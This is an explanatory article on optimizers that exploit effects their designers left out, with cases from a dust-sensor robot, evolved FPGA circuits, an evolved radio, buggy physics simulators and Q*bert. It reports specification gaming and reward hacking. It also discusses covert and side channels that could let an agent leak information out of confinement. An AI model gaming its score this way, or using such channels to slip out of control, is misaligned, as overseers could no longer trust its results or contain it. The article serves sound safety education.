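# AI discovery of facts unknown to humans and exploitation of unmodelled channels

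## What does it mean for an AI to use a channel its designers did not model?

An artificial agent that learns how its surroundings work can learn things its designers don't know. Much of this knowledge will be useless to it, but some may let it score well, or affect the world outside its intended setting, in ways nobody planned for. AI safety theorists have discussed this as a hazard of capable systems since at least 2015, and a similar problem arose in computer security decades earlier. The cases people cite range from the trivial (a robot fools a cheap sensor) to the hypothetical (a machine exploits physics that no human has discovered). People often use the same examples to support quite different claims, so the terms need careful definition.

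### A robot and a dust sensor

To find a good routine for a robot that cleans a flat, engineers might let a program try thousands of routines and keep those that end with the lowest reading on a cheap dust sensor. That program is an **optimizer**, meaning any process that searches among candidates and keeps those that score well. Biological evolution is also an optimizer. So is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and a numerical reward strengthens the ones that worked, and so is an agent that compares plans before it acts. The **score** is the measured quantity that the optimizer raises, called fitness in evolution and reward in reinforcement learning. For the robot, a lower dust reading gives a higher score.

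The engineers also base their expectations on a **designers' model**, a partly written and partly assumed account of the system and its surroundings. This model describes how the brushes, the dust and the sensor fit together. In it, the sensor's reading depends only on dust.

That is false for real sensors of this kind, which count particles by the light they scatter, because water droplets scatter light too. Samad, Melchor Mimiaga and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating a Low-Cost Dryer Designed for Low-Cost PM Sensors*, put two low-cost sensors in a test chamber and ran a vaporizer for three minutes. Water alone raised the readings from under 10 micrograms per cubic metre to between 325 and 450. They then turned on a small heater around one sensor's air inlet, and about five minutes later the unheated sensor read almost twice as high as the heated one. Streuber, Park and Sousan (2022),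 in *Laboratory and Field Evaluations of the GeoAir2 Air Quality Monitor*, tested two indoor monitors with salt particles at steady concentrations while raising the humidity in steps to 90%. One monitor's readings rose by between 100% and 137%, and the other's by between 181% and 425%. The second monitor was the model that Samad and colleagues had picked as the best of the low-cost ones.

So the reading is roughly *r* = *d* + *w*, where *d* comes from dust and *w* from water, and the engineers have left out *w*. A routine that ends with the robot parked beside a warm radiator may well get a lower reading even though the flat is as dusty as before. The optimizer can find this routine without any concept of humidity, by trying the radiator once by accident and keeping what worked. The path from parking spot to warm air to sensor is an **unmodelled channel**, which is a causal path from an agent's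 actions to its score or to the outside world that the designers' model leaves out.

### Bad scores and bad models of the world

Suppose the engineers had scored the robot by the weight of dust it sweeps into its bin. The robot could then score highly by tipping the bin out on the carpet and sweeping up the same dust again. This would be a **misspecified score**, which rewards the wrong thing even when the designers' model of the world is correct.

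Many writers group the radiator and bin cases together. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title phrase for behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses the outcome its designers wanted, which covers both robots. One way to distinguish them is to ask whether the behaviour would still earn reward if the world worked as the designers believed. Emptying the bin on the carpet would still earn it, but parking by the radiator would not.

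*AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction within reward hacking, the usual name for obtaining reward in unintended ways. It separates flawed reward signals, which designers fix by changing what they reward, from environments with bugs or missing constraints, which they fix by changing the environment. It calls the boundary fuzzy because rewards and environments jointly specify a task. With the dust sensor, for example, the engineers could close the same loophole either by fitting a heater to the inlet or by subtracting a humidity correction from the score.

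*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) instead sorts exploits by location. One of its four levels covers the tools, logs, tests and observation channels people use to check on a system. The radiator trick belongs at that level, but so does an agent rewriting the tests for its own code, which every programmer knows is possible. An exploit's location is therefore weak evidence of what people knew.

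### Overlooked by someone, or unknown to everyone

The robot found an effect of humidity that its engineers had overlooked, but anybody who works on air quality could have warned them about it. A **human-unknown fact** is rarer. It is a regularity that no human knew when the optimizer began to use it. Designers can guard against overlooked effects by searching the literature or hiring a specialist, but neither would reveal a human-unknown fact. An optimizer that had exploited the effect of droplets on light-scattering sensors before anyone noticed it would have been using a human-unknown fact, even though the effect is now routine knowledge.

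Such a fact can be an ordinary detail rather than a new law of nature. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, notes that an agent might know the true physics and the starting conditions and still be able to infer the consequences only very approximately. People are in that position with most physical objects. For example, nobody knows how air circulates behind the sofa in one particular flat, but a robot could learn this. A claim that an AI "discovered something no human knew" can therefore be true but unimpressive. For safety, the important questions are what the fact lets the agent do and whether people could have anticipated it.

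Using a fact is also different from representing it. Evolution exploits regularities without anything that should be called knowledge, but a trained neural network may have **latent knowledge**, which is information that it represents and uses internally but that does not appear in its reports. If the robot's network had an internal variable that tracked humidity while its logs referred only to dust, that variable would be latent knowledge.

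### Three grades of surprise

An agent's option can catch people out to different degrees:

1. People could have listed the option and did not. Ask an air-quality engineer how to lower the reading without cleaning, and drying the air will come up within a minute.
2. People would not have thought of the option, but they recognise it as workable once they see it. A long forced win in chess is like this for a weak player, who would never find it and can still check it move by move.
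3. People would not recognise the option as workable even with the plan in front of them, because it rests on facts they lack.

The standard illustration of the third grade comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who wrote many of the explanatory pages on the website Arbital. Suppose someone asks a 10th-century householder how to cool a house. The householder might suggest building somewhere cooler or running stream water through the living room, which are both good ideas. The householder could not come up with an air conditioner, and a complete drawing of one would not help much. An air conditioner works because a fluid heats up when a compressor squeezes it and cools when it expands again, so it can shed heat outdoors and take up heat indoors, and because electricity can drive the compressor. Someone who knows nothing about electricity or the relation between pressure and temperature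 would see a box of pipes in the drawing and have no reason to expect cold air from it.

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) assumes that nobody runs the air conditioner or explains it, a condition that retellings tend to omit. A minute beside a working one would convince the householder. The third grade concerns only what people can judge in advance from the plan. The example does not support the much stronger claim that an agent might have options humans could never understand, even after a patient explanation, since a 10th-century householder could presumably have learned some thermodynamics.

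An option's grade also depends on who is judging it. A plan to park by the radiator looks pointless to engineers who have never heard of the droplet problem, so for them it would be in the third grade. It seems better to judge by the best-informed people the designers could have consulted, because otherwise one team's ignorance would be enough to make something a superhuman discovery. By that standard, an option reaches the third grade only if it rests on some human-unknown fact, but resting on such a fact isn't enough to put it there. For example, nobody may know that a certain floorboard is loose, but people shown a plan that relies on a loose floorboard will have no trouble believing it.

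### Uncontainable agents and rich domains

The general condition here is **cognitive uncontainability**, in which people cannot survey all the options an agent may consider. It is always relative to a domain and a group of people. Yudkowsky gives the example of a strong chess program playing a novice. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but can easily contain it in the wider world, because the program will not reach out and knock over the board.

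An agent is usually unpredictable because it is smarter than the person trying to predict it. Anyone who could predict each move of Deep Blue, IBM's champion chess computer, could play at least as well by making those moves. But a program that is weaker than a human overall can be just as unpredictable if it searches where people have trouble looking, and Yudkowsky suggests that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms can be read this way. Surprise alone is therefore poor evidence that a program is smarter than people.

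The third grade corresponds to **strong cognitive uncontainability**, in which an agent has an option that people would not recognise as workable even if they saw it, because it relies on facts they don't know. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that people who do not know all the rules of a domain cannot easily set a low upper limit on how well an agent might do in it. People disagree about how far this applies to real agents, largely because they disagree about how completely humans already know the rules.

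The domain therefore matters as much as the agent. A **rich domain** is one whose known rules do not let people place firm limits on what an agent can achieve in it. Tic-tac-toe on paper is not rich, because a child can learn perfect play, and no opponent, however intelligent, can then do better than draw. A domain can also be difficult without being rich. Arbital describes a problem with one high-scoring solution that no feasible computation can find, where all other solutions score the same and a brilliant agent may do no better than a dull one. Chess as a formal game has an enormous number of possible positions, but its rules still let people say with certainty that no program will ever move a bishop from a light square to a dark one.

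A chess game played across a real table can be won in ways that the rules of chess don't describe. The Arbital page *real is rich* lists bribing the opponent with candy, drugging the opponent, switching pieces unnoticed, and sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. Another item is forcing badly designed circuits to act as a radio, and an evolutionary search over real transistors once produced more or less this result. The last item is getting whatever winning was supposed to bring in some entirely different way, which leaves the list open-ended.

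The idea that learning human-unknown facts is a property of advanced AI comes from the same set of pages. *Advanced agent properties* ends with a list, marked as work in progress, that includes "learning of human-unknown facts" without explanation. The reasoning, given in the page's discussion of uncontainability, is that an agent with knowledge people lack may search outside the causal events people know how to model, and find a solution they would not have recognised as one.

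### Where a channel can lead

Unlike the radiator channel, which leads to the score, some channels lead out of confinement. Engineers use that word for any arrangement that keeps a program from affecting or informing anything they have not approved. If the robot has no network connection but a neighbour's smart speaker can hear its motor, the robot could use the sound to send information out of the flat.

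Security researchers have studied such paths for half a century. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from leaking that data to the program's owner. Even if the customer blocks messages and shared files, the program can encode data in the bill for its services. It can also send one bit at a time by opening and closing a file while a second program checks whether the file is in use. Or it can vary its balance of computing and disk activity, which changes the machine's speed in ways that another running program can detect. This last channel is slow and noisy, but with suitable coding it works as long as the effect is greater than zero. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

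Two terms come from this tradition. A **side channel** is an unintended physical or timing effect through which a system reveals information. NIST's *side channel* entry mentions running time, power use and electromagnetic emissions. A **covert channel** is a path not meant for communication that a program or agent uses to send information. MITRE's *CWE-514*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, uses the term more broadly for any transfer of information in a way the designers did not intend.

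An agent can find an unmodelled channel to its score by blind trial and error, because the sensor registers the effect and every trial gives feedback. A channel that carries information out of confinement, unlike one to the score, needs a receiver to pick up the signal, and blind trial and error will not favour it unless the escape somehow affects the score. An agent is therefore much more likely to use such a channel on purpose if it has some model of the outside world.

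### Why lists of channels stay incomplete

Designers listing a system's channels normally start from its interface, meaning its inputs and outputs. *Embedded Agency* explains what this leaves out by comparing two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he observes only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head. Emmy acts in the real world. She is inside the environment she is trying to influence, is made of the same kind of parts, is smaller than it, and has no well-defined input and output channels.

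Yudkowsky calls the line around Alexei a Cartesian boundary, which only sensory information and motor commands can cross. Physical agents keep violating it. His *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* gives the examples of an agent that drops an anvil on its own head and a person who eats a psychedelic mushroom, which changes how the person thinks as well as what they see.

The robot's specification treats it like Alexei, as something separate from its environment, with wheels and a brush for output and a dust sensor for input. The actual machine is part of its environment, like Emmy. It has weight, gives off heat, hums, draws current and stirs the air, and each of these is a causal path that no one wrote down because no one had a use for it. Even if the engineers added all of these to the specification, it would still be incomplete. Like Emmy, the engineers are smaller than the world they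 are part of, so any model that fits in their heads or their computers has to leave most of it out.

Most of the paths missing from the designers' list are useless to the agent, so an incomplete list is not necessarily dangerous. The robot's shadow, for example, is unlikely ever to earn it a point. The agent is also smaller than the world, so its own model is incomplete too, though it may omit different things. An omitted path starts to matter when the optimizer's search reaches it and its effect is strong enough to change the score or get a signal out.

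## What did evolved circuits find in real hardware?

The most closely studied cases of an optimizer using paths its designers had left out come from electronics. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex let an evolutionary search wire up real components and scored each circuit only on its output. Some of the winning circuits broke basic rules of circuit design, and one was still hard to explain after a long attempt. Parts of the story are stranger than the popular versions, but the papers support a narrower claim than the one people often cite them for, which is that a blind search can find physics unknown to science.

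### Evolution on a physical chip

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip that a user can rewire using software. It has a grid of small cells. Each cell can compute a simple logical function, such as AND or OR, of the signals from its neighbours. Memory on the chip determines which function each cell computes and where its inputs come from. Writing new bits into that memory produces a physically different circuit almost at once.

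Describing an FPGA as a logic machine is a simplification. Its cells are made of transistors, whose voltages vary continuously. The transistors amplify so strongly that a cell's output normally moves quickly to one of two extremes, which engineers call 0 and 1. Engineers can ignore the voltages in between if they follow certain rules. The most important rule applies to feedback, where a cell's output can travel round a loop and affect its own input. Designers make the signal wait, usually for the tick of a clock, so that every voltage has time to settle. The logical description is accurate for circuits that follow these rules, but may not be for circuits that break them.

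Engineers who evolve circuits can test candidates in a simulator, but then the search can use only the effects that the simulator models. They can instead load each candidate onto a real chip and measure what it does. Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes the first experiment to evolve an FPGA's configuration this way.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

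Thompson wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This is trivial with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the input, but he supplied neither. Each cell passes a signal on in a few nanoseconds, while the two tones have periods of 1 and 0.1 milliseconds, so the circuit had to measure intervals up to about five orders of magnitude longer than the delay of a single cell. Thompson reports that many people thought this would be impossible.

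The experiment used a 10 by 10 corner of a Xilinx XC6216, a chip with 64 by 64 cells. A string of 1,800 bits specified the wiring and function of all 100 cells. The search started from 50 random strings. Each generation kept the best string unchanged and added 49 new ones made from parents picked by rank, often by splicing two parents, with an average of 2.7 bits flipped per string.

To score a candidate, the apparatus played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An analogue integrator, which adds up a voltage over time, gave one reading per burst. Up to a constant factor, the score was

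*score* = | *k*₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − *k*₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |

so a circuit scored well if its average output differed between the tones, in either direction. The two constants differ by less than 1%, and the reason is interesting. A square wave is high for half the time at any frequency, so a circuit that merely copies its input ought to score zero. In practice the integration of the waves was slightly sensitive to frequency. When Thompson set both constants to 1, copying the input earned a small reward and the search got stuck there. This was an unmodelled channel in the measuring equipment itself, and he closed it by adjusting the constants until copying earned nothing.

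None of the first 50 circuits showed any ability at the task. The best one produced a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. By generation 220 the best circuit was basically copying its input, and by generation 650 its output stayed mostly high for the lower tone. The waveforms around generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer", because the cells were passing through intermediate voltages that digital design rules out. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The last rare spikes disappeared at about generation 4,100, and Thompson stopped at 5,000. The run took two to three weeks.

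### Cells with no path to the output

Thompson first removed every cell and wire with no connected path to the output, about half of them. He then looked for the largest set of cells he could fix at constant values without affecting performance. This left 32 working cells, including some that the first step had removed. Fixing the values of those cells made the circuit worse, even though they had no path to the output. The damage was mostly slight, such as a stray pulse or a short delay. Fixing one of the cells did much more damage, although its computed result was not sent anywhere. Two working connections also passed through that cell.

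Thompson reported 32 cells and suggested that the disconnected ones may have acted through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Popular accounts often give 37 cells and say that the disconnected ones acted through magnetic flux.

Retellings also tend to exaggerate how fragile the circuit was. It worked perfectly over the whole 10 °C range that occurred during the run, centred on a chip temperature of about 31 °C. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, wrongly says that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab. To test the circuit outside that range, Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. In both cases the boundary between "low tone" and "high tone" shifted, and the output for one of the tones flickered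 to the wrong value for a small fraction of the time. Some drift was to be expected, because the circuit's only clock was the natural speed of its components, which depends on temperature.

Thompson also loaded the final population into a completely different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and a further 100 generations restored perfect performance. The same thing happened when he moved the new population back. The search had tuned each circuit to one patch of silicon, but whatever the circuits were using was also available elsewhere on the chip, which counts against the idea that everything depended on a freak defect.

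### How did it measure time?

Thompson and his Sussex colleague Paul Layzell later examined the circuit in much more detail. They first treated it as ordinary logic and drew its logic diagram, which had three parts, A, B and C, with several feedback loops. Whenever the input was high, gates in A and B broke all of the loops there. (An AND gate outputs 0 if either input is 0, so a single 0 can cut a loop.) According to the diagram, A and B would therefore freeze within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high. Part C contained one more loop, which supplied the output, and the oscilloscope showed that this was also steady.

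The circuit's output changed only when the input fell. Thompson and Layzell tested it with single pulses, which it had never received during evolution, and within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a pulse the output was correct for that pulse's length. The high part of the wave lasts 500 microseconds in one tone and 50 in the other. The circuit was apparently inactive for nearly all of that time, yet its output depended on how long the pulse had lasted. A normal timer has to do something during the pulse, such as count ticks or charge a capacitor.

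They found this hard to believe and tried several ways of catching the circuit at work:

- Its power consumption fell to the resting level during the pulse.
- They routed internal signals out to a pin, one at a time. This sometimes upset the circuit, but they managed to observe at least one signal from every loop while it was still telling pulses apart, and there was never any activity during a pulse.
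- They built a detector out of two cells to catch pulses too brief to show up at a pin. It detected none.
- They simulated the circuit with a wide range of delays and stray capacitances, and the simulated version never did the task.
- They rebuilt it from separate small chips, copying the way the FPGA implements its gates and imitating the relative delays. That version didn't work either.

The best clue came from the circuit's ancestry. Thompson and Layzell examined the first circuit in the run that responded to frequency. After each pulse it oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length, whereas its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower one. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them had changed details such as the source of an input that a cell did not use. These changes had no effect in the designers' model of the chip,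 but the ability to measure time first appeared with them.

From this, the researchers could explain most of the final circuit. The length of the pulse leaves some trace in part A, so when the input falls, A begins to oscillate from a slightly different starting state. B and C turn the difference in the first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation into a steady output. The researchers reproduced the behaviour of B and C in simulation and found that it depended on the exact delays along the connections from A. The unconnected cells all lay on or beside those connections, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells. So the cells were adjusting signal delays, a much less exotic role than most retellings give them. The analysis did not identify the physical coupling involved.

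It could not explain the trace itself. Thompson and Layzell ruled out a beat, the slow rise and fall that two fast oscillations produce when their frequencies nearly match, because a beat requires activity and there was none during the pulse. A beat had been an obvious candidate because a slow oscillator that Thompson had earlier evolved in a simulated chip worked this way, according to Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*. They also ruled out metastability, a condition in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1, and heat from the circuit's own operation. They guessed that some unidentified parasitic capacitance (the unintended ability of wires and transistors to hold a little charge) was slowly charging or discharging during the pulse. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, also give parasitic capacitance only as a possibility.

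Thompson and Layzell thought it highly unlikely that the circuit would run well for weeks and then slip into some other pattern, because every high half of the input wave forces the whole circuit back into the same logic state. Their explanation of the circuit was incomplete, but it let them draw this conclusion about its long-term behaviour without knowing how its timer worked.

### The evolved radio

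Layzell had grown frustrated with FPGAs, partly because test equipment can't reach most of their insides. He built a board called the evolvable motherboard, which he could plug any components into. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) reports that the board had about 1,500 electronic switches, and that a computer could set them all in under a millisecond to connect the components in new ways.

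He used it to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a repeating signal. The usual design gets its timing from a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Layzell supplied ten transistors and no capacitors and set a target of 25 kHz. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so a score that rewarded only oscillation would have given the search nothing to work with at the start. He therefore rewarded any strong output as well, even if it was noise. The scoring formula was

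*score* = *a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|), if *f* is above 60 Hz

*score* = *a*, if *f* is 60 Hz or below

Here *a* is the average strength of the output and *f* is its average frequency over 20 samples 100 microseconds apart. The ratio of the lowest to the highest sampled frequency rewards steadiness. The last bracket rises as *f* approaches the target and falls beyond it.

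Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, with a frequency within 1% of the target and a strength of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only weak signals of 10 to 50 millivolts with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were picking up and amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory. The score was based on 20 samples covering only 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to score well.

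The formula shows how the search could arrive at radios. Bird and Layzell say that the frequency converter gave 3 volts at the target frequency. If *k* is the converter's constant and *a* is in volts, a steady 25 kHz signal added 3 points to a circuit's score, while an amplitude of 50 millivolts added only 0.05. The amplitude reward therefore can't directly account for the radios' high scores, but it was enough to favour amplifiers over circuits that did nothing. An amplifier strengthens whatever signal reaches its input. Once the amplified signal exceeded 10 millivolts, the converter could measure its frequency, and the circuit could earn the much larger frequency reward whether or not it had generated the signal itself.

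A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks on the printed circuit board served as the aerial, and they led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand near and fell if that person was earthed. This is good evidence that the input was sensitive. The evidence that the signals came from the PCs is less direct, since the paper describes no trial with the PCs switched off.

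Bird and Layzell chose the 60 Hz cut-off to avoid rewarding circuits for picking up the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity, but they overlooked the radio waves in the same room. The case doesn't fit neatly under either bad scores or bad models of the world. The score rewarded noise, a flaw that Layzell knowingly accepted. But the high scores also depended on the radio waves, because without them an amplifier would have scored little more than the small reward for amplitude.

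Some evolved circuits also depended on other equipment in the room. In earlier experiments, Layzell found circuits that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to watch them. They had been connected to zero volts through the oscilloscope's resistance of 10 million ohms. When he simulated one of these circuits with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, it worked.

Some evolved oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a nearby soldering iron from the mains. They didn't need the iron to run, since they worked again after the computer reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off. But they failed if the computer set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell inferred that the oscillation depended on some starting condition, perhaps a stored charge, that arose only when the switches closed in a particular sequence. Disconnecting the iron apparently sent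 a tiny disturbance through the power supply, despite extensive filtering, and that was enough to end the oscillation.

The successful oscillators are harder to explain than the radio. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%. A simulation that included all the parasitic capacitance the researchers expected to find did not oscillate. They established that a typical circuit was not using beats. They suspected that the switches played an important part but could not probe the circuitry inside them.

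### An older example in a dish of chemicals

Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had built its own sensor in a comparable way. In 1958 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask put platinum electrodes into a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current between them. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest and dissolved where it was weak. Whenever the system responded as he wanted, Pask let in more current, which allowed more growth. In about half a day he trained one system to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. He grew others that could detect magnetism or differences in acidity.

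Pask had not specified what part of the system would detect sound. The threads were sensitive to vibration, temperature, chemistry and magnetic fields, and the reward reinforced whichever sensitivity was useful. However, Pask set out to make a system that could detect sound, whereas nobody in Layzell's laboratory was trying to make a radio.

### Attempts on modern chips

Follow-up work on FPGAs was difficult for a long time because Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series, whose configuration format was public, and manufacturers moved to encrypted or undocumented formats. Researchers cannot easily evolve a configuration without knowing what each bit does. Some groups got results on other hardware. The review *Evolution in Materio* (2006) mentions evolved FPGA oscillators and another evolved FPGA tone discriminator very similar to Thompson's. In *Evolution in materio*, Harding and Miller (2004)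 evolved a tone discriminator in liquid crystal, which is not an electronic component in the ordinary sense.

In 2015, hobbyist-style reverse engineering revealed the configuration format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter used it to restart this line of work in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021). As a first check, they loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, which shows that chips that are interchangeable as logic devices still have measurable physical differences.

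They then evolved circuits on a block of 96 cells without a clock. The first task, producing large swings in voltage, was easy. For the second, they reproduced an earlier Thompson experiment by evolving an oscillator with a period of about a millisecond. They counted each circuit's pulses over one second and scored it on how close the count was to the target. The best circuit reached the maximum score within 100 generations, but its pulses were irregular, and its measured frequency could be off by as much as 100 Hz. They suggest, among other possible causes, that a one-second test may be too short to enforce a regular rhythm. Counting pulses also doesn't measure how evenly they are spaced, so part of the problem may be a misspecified score rather than a property of the silicon.

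This oscillator was far more fragile than Thompson's discriminator. It gave no output on two of three other chips of the same model, and ran at about 30 kHz on the third. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude, and then the output dropped to zero. After the chip was refrigerated to 7 °C, the oscillator took several minutes to start working. In both cases the evolved behaviour returned once the chip was back near its normal temperature.

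Whitley and colleagues were still trying to reproduce the tone discriminator when they published. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a successful reproduction on an iCE40, using a method that allows over 130 times more reconfigurations per second than earlier ones. Fast gates can therefore be made to separate slow tones on a newer chip from a different manufacturer. They may work by a different effect, because two circuits can pass the same test in different ways, and finding out would take an examination like Thompson and Layzell's.

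Later work includes Whitley's doctoral dissertation at Indiana University, *The Intrinsic Evolution of Reconfigurable Electronic Circuitry* (2024), and *BitstreamEvolution*, a free software toolchain for running such experiments on an iCE40 board with a small microcontroller. The toolchain's documentation describes how to score circuits on pulse count and voltage variation, but not on telling tones apart.

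### What was unknown to science?

Most of these effects were well known but outside the design rules. Electronics engineers know that logic gates are amplifiers, that feedback without a clock behaves unpredictably, that heat changes the speed of a chip, that computers emit radio waves and that an oscilloscope draws a little current from whatever it measures. They exclude these effects because they make circuits impractical to design on paper. An evolutionary search needs no equations, but Thompson points out that a human designer who allowed these effects would need equations for the electrical interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in the system.

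Some of the facts were unknown to anyone but of an ordinary kind. Nobody had measured the exact delay along each connection in one corner of Thompson's chip, and the search tuned a circuit to those delays. They count as human-unknown facts in the same way as a loose floorboard that nobody has noticed.

The trace that a pulse left in Thompson's circuit has a much better claim to being a discovery. Nobody knew beforehand that this kind of chip could retain the length of a pulse while none of its signals were changing, and two people who knew the circuit very well failed to identify the cause. The effect is still weak evidence against the known laws of physics, because the circuit is complicated and their best guess at the cause, stray charge, is conventional. Layzell's oscillators may contain something similar, but they received less study.

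Thompson's circuit is also a real example of an option that experts would not recognise as workable even after seeing the plan. An engineer who simulated the finished design in advance would have concluded that it could not do the job, yet a search with no knowledge of physics produced it. The consequences were tiny because the circuit could only change the voltage on one pin.

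## What do optimizers find in simulators, games and automated checkers?

Thompson's circuits ran on a real chip, so every effect they used was physically real. But engineers usually test candidates in a simulator, a game or a program that marks answers instead, because software runs trials much faster than physical equipment. The optimizer's score then depends on whatever the program computes, including any errors.

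### A simulator has its own laws of physics

A physics simulator is a program that calculates how objects would move. It is meant to follow Newton's laws but can only approximate them. It advances time in small steps, whereas real time is continuous, and it stores numbers with limited precision and range. It also needs a rule for collisions, because two simulated blocks can overlap at the end of a step and must then be pushed apart. The program's rules, including these compromises, determine how a simulated creature can move, even where they depart from Newton's laws.

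In a simple case it is possible to work out exactly what the time steps do. Suppose a weight bounces on a frictionless spring, with position *x* and velocity *v*, and the program uses the simplest version of Euler's method. At each step of length *h*, the program assumes that the velocity and the force stay constant until the next step:

new *x* = *x* + *hv*

new *v* = *v* − *hω*²*x*

Here *ω* is 2π times the number of bounces per second. The energy is proportional to *v*² + *ω*²*x*², and putting the new values into that expression gives

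new energy = (1 + *h*²*ω*²) × old energy

A real spring of this kind would keep the same energy forever, but the simulated one gains a little at every step. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 4% in energy every second. If it bounces ten times a second, its energy grows about fiftyfold every second, so rapid shaking creates energy from nothing in this simulation.

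Karl Sims ran into a fault of this kind in the 1990s when he evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. His simulator first calculated motion with a simple Euler method, which was good enough for ordinary movement. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, some of the creatures he was breeding to swim twitched small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Creatures he was breeding to jump exploited a fault in the collision code, which threw them into the air if they knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way. Sims patched both faults, and the creatures then evolved ways of moving that obeyed physics.

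The problem was that Sims's simulator did not behave as he believed, not that he rewarded fast swimming or high jumping. A specialist in numerical methods could have warned him about the swimmers, since textbooks cover the weakness of Euler's method. The corner trick exploited a peculiarity of his own code, so probably nobody knew about it.

### Long steps, huge forces and stacked atoms

The same collection describes a project by Nick Cheney and colleagues to evolve soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator set the length of its time steps by the number of cells, with shorter steps for larger bodies. The search produced creatures of only a few cells, which got long steps. During a long step, a creature's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed them upward, and the creature vibrated across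 the floor. The designers knew their own rule for step length but had overlooked that it let a creature's body determine how accurately its physics was simulated. They raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the steps were calculated.

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft on the deck of a carrier. The plane hooks a cable, and the software varies the pressure on two drums that hold the cable back. Solutions scored well if they put little stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. Forces too large for the computer to store could roll over to zero, and the program then recorded an extremely violent stop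 as a perfectly gentle one. Programmers have long known about numerical overflow, but Feldt did not know that it could happen in his simulator. This led him to suggest using evolution deliberately to find software bugs.

William Punch worked with physicists who wanted new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, perhaps like the hollow cages called buckyballs. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search algorithm put all the atoms at the same point, where the model gave a very low energy. After the physicists patched the model, the search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

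*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* lists the carbon case under misspecified scores, but it seems closer to the radiator than to the emptied dustbin. The physicists did want low energy, and stacked atoms would not have had low energy if the model had matched the world. The case also involved no unknown fact. Physicists know that atoms can't all sit at one point, which may be why nobody thought to include that in the model.

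The collection's organisers gathered these stories by writing to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, with the submitters as co-authors. The stories are decent evidence that such faults occur in many kinds of software. They can't show how often, because people volunteer their best stories, the organisers picked the best of those, and nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. The paper takes the diversity of the stories as a sign of how common such surprises are, but the surprises could be diverse and still rare. However, the collection could also miss small exploits, since one that raised a score by 2% might go unnoticed.

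### A bug in Q*bert

*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) tested an evolutionary method from the 1970s on eight Atari games, including Q*bert, in which a character hops between platforms while avoiding enemies. The player was a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, which received images of the screen and chose joystick moves. In each round, the program made 798 randomly altered copies of the network, let each play one episode, and moved the network towards a weighted average of the 50 copies that scored the most points in the game. There were three training runs per game, each lasting ten hours on 400 processors.

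One network learned to complete the first level and then hop around seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink and the game kept adding points instead of moving on to the second level. The score reached nearly a million by the time limit, while the previous record for a learning program was about 24,000. The on-screen counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over repeatedly.

The trick was unreliable. The finished network scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games that differed only in how long the player stood still at the start. That fits the best run's average of about 263,000 points. The other two runs averaged about 17,000 and 5,000.

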